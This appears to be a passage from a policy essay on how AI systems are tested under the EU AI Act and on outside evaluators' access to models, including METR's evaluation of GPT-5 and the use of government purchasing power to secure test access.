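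Two rules limit this freedom. The intended purpose includes what the provider promises in its advertising, so a company that advertises a chatbot for every language can't defend testing it only in English. The provider also has to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, such as patients sending a second message, or from interaction with other systems.

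But the duty to consider foreseeable misuse is only a partial check, because the provider has to assess and reduce the risk but doesn't necessarily have to test the system in those conditions. It could make the chatbot hand over to a nurse after one message, which would solve the problem. It might also argue that a warning in the instructions is enough, and patients who ignore the warning will be using the chatbot in a condition nobody has tested. For most high-risk uses the provider also assesses its own compliance, although many medical devices need approval from an outside body. National authorities can investigate once a system is on the market.

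In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a hospital that wants a broader test has to ask for one itself.

### Access for outside evaluators

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable new models have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

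Most outside evaluators of AI models have no legal right to access, so the developer decides which version they test, for how long, and whether they can read the model's reasoning. METR had unusually good access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It could read the model's reasoning and got answers to its questions about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. DOT&E's Director, by contrast, has a legal right to the Defense Department's data and sends the same report to Congress and the Secretary.

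Voluntary access is still valuable, because it lets evaluators find things they would otherwise miss. But an evaluator who hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason not to press too hard for an awkward test condition, and the developer can refuse without explanation.

A large customer is in a stronger position because it can make access for testing a condition of the contract. The US government has already used its buying power over AI companies for another purpose. According to War on the Rocks, the June memorandum requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their models. The Pentagon could use the same buying power to get a model before release and enough information to test it over a failing network.
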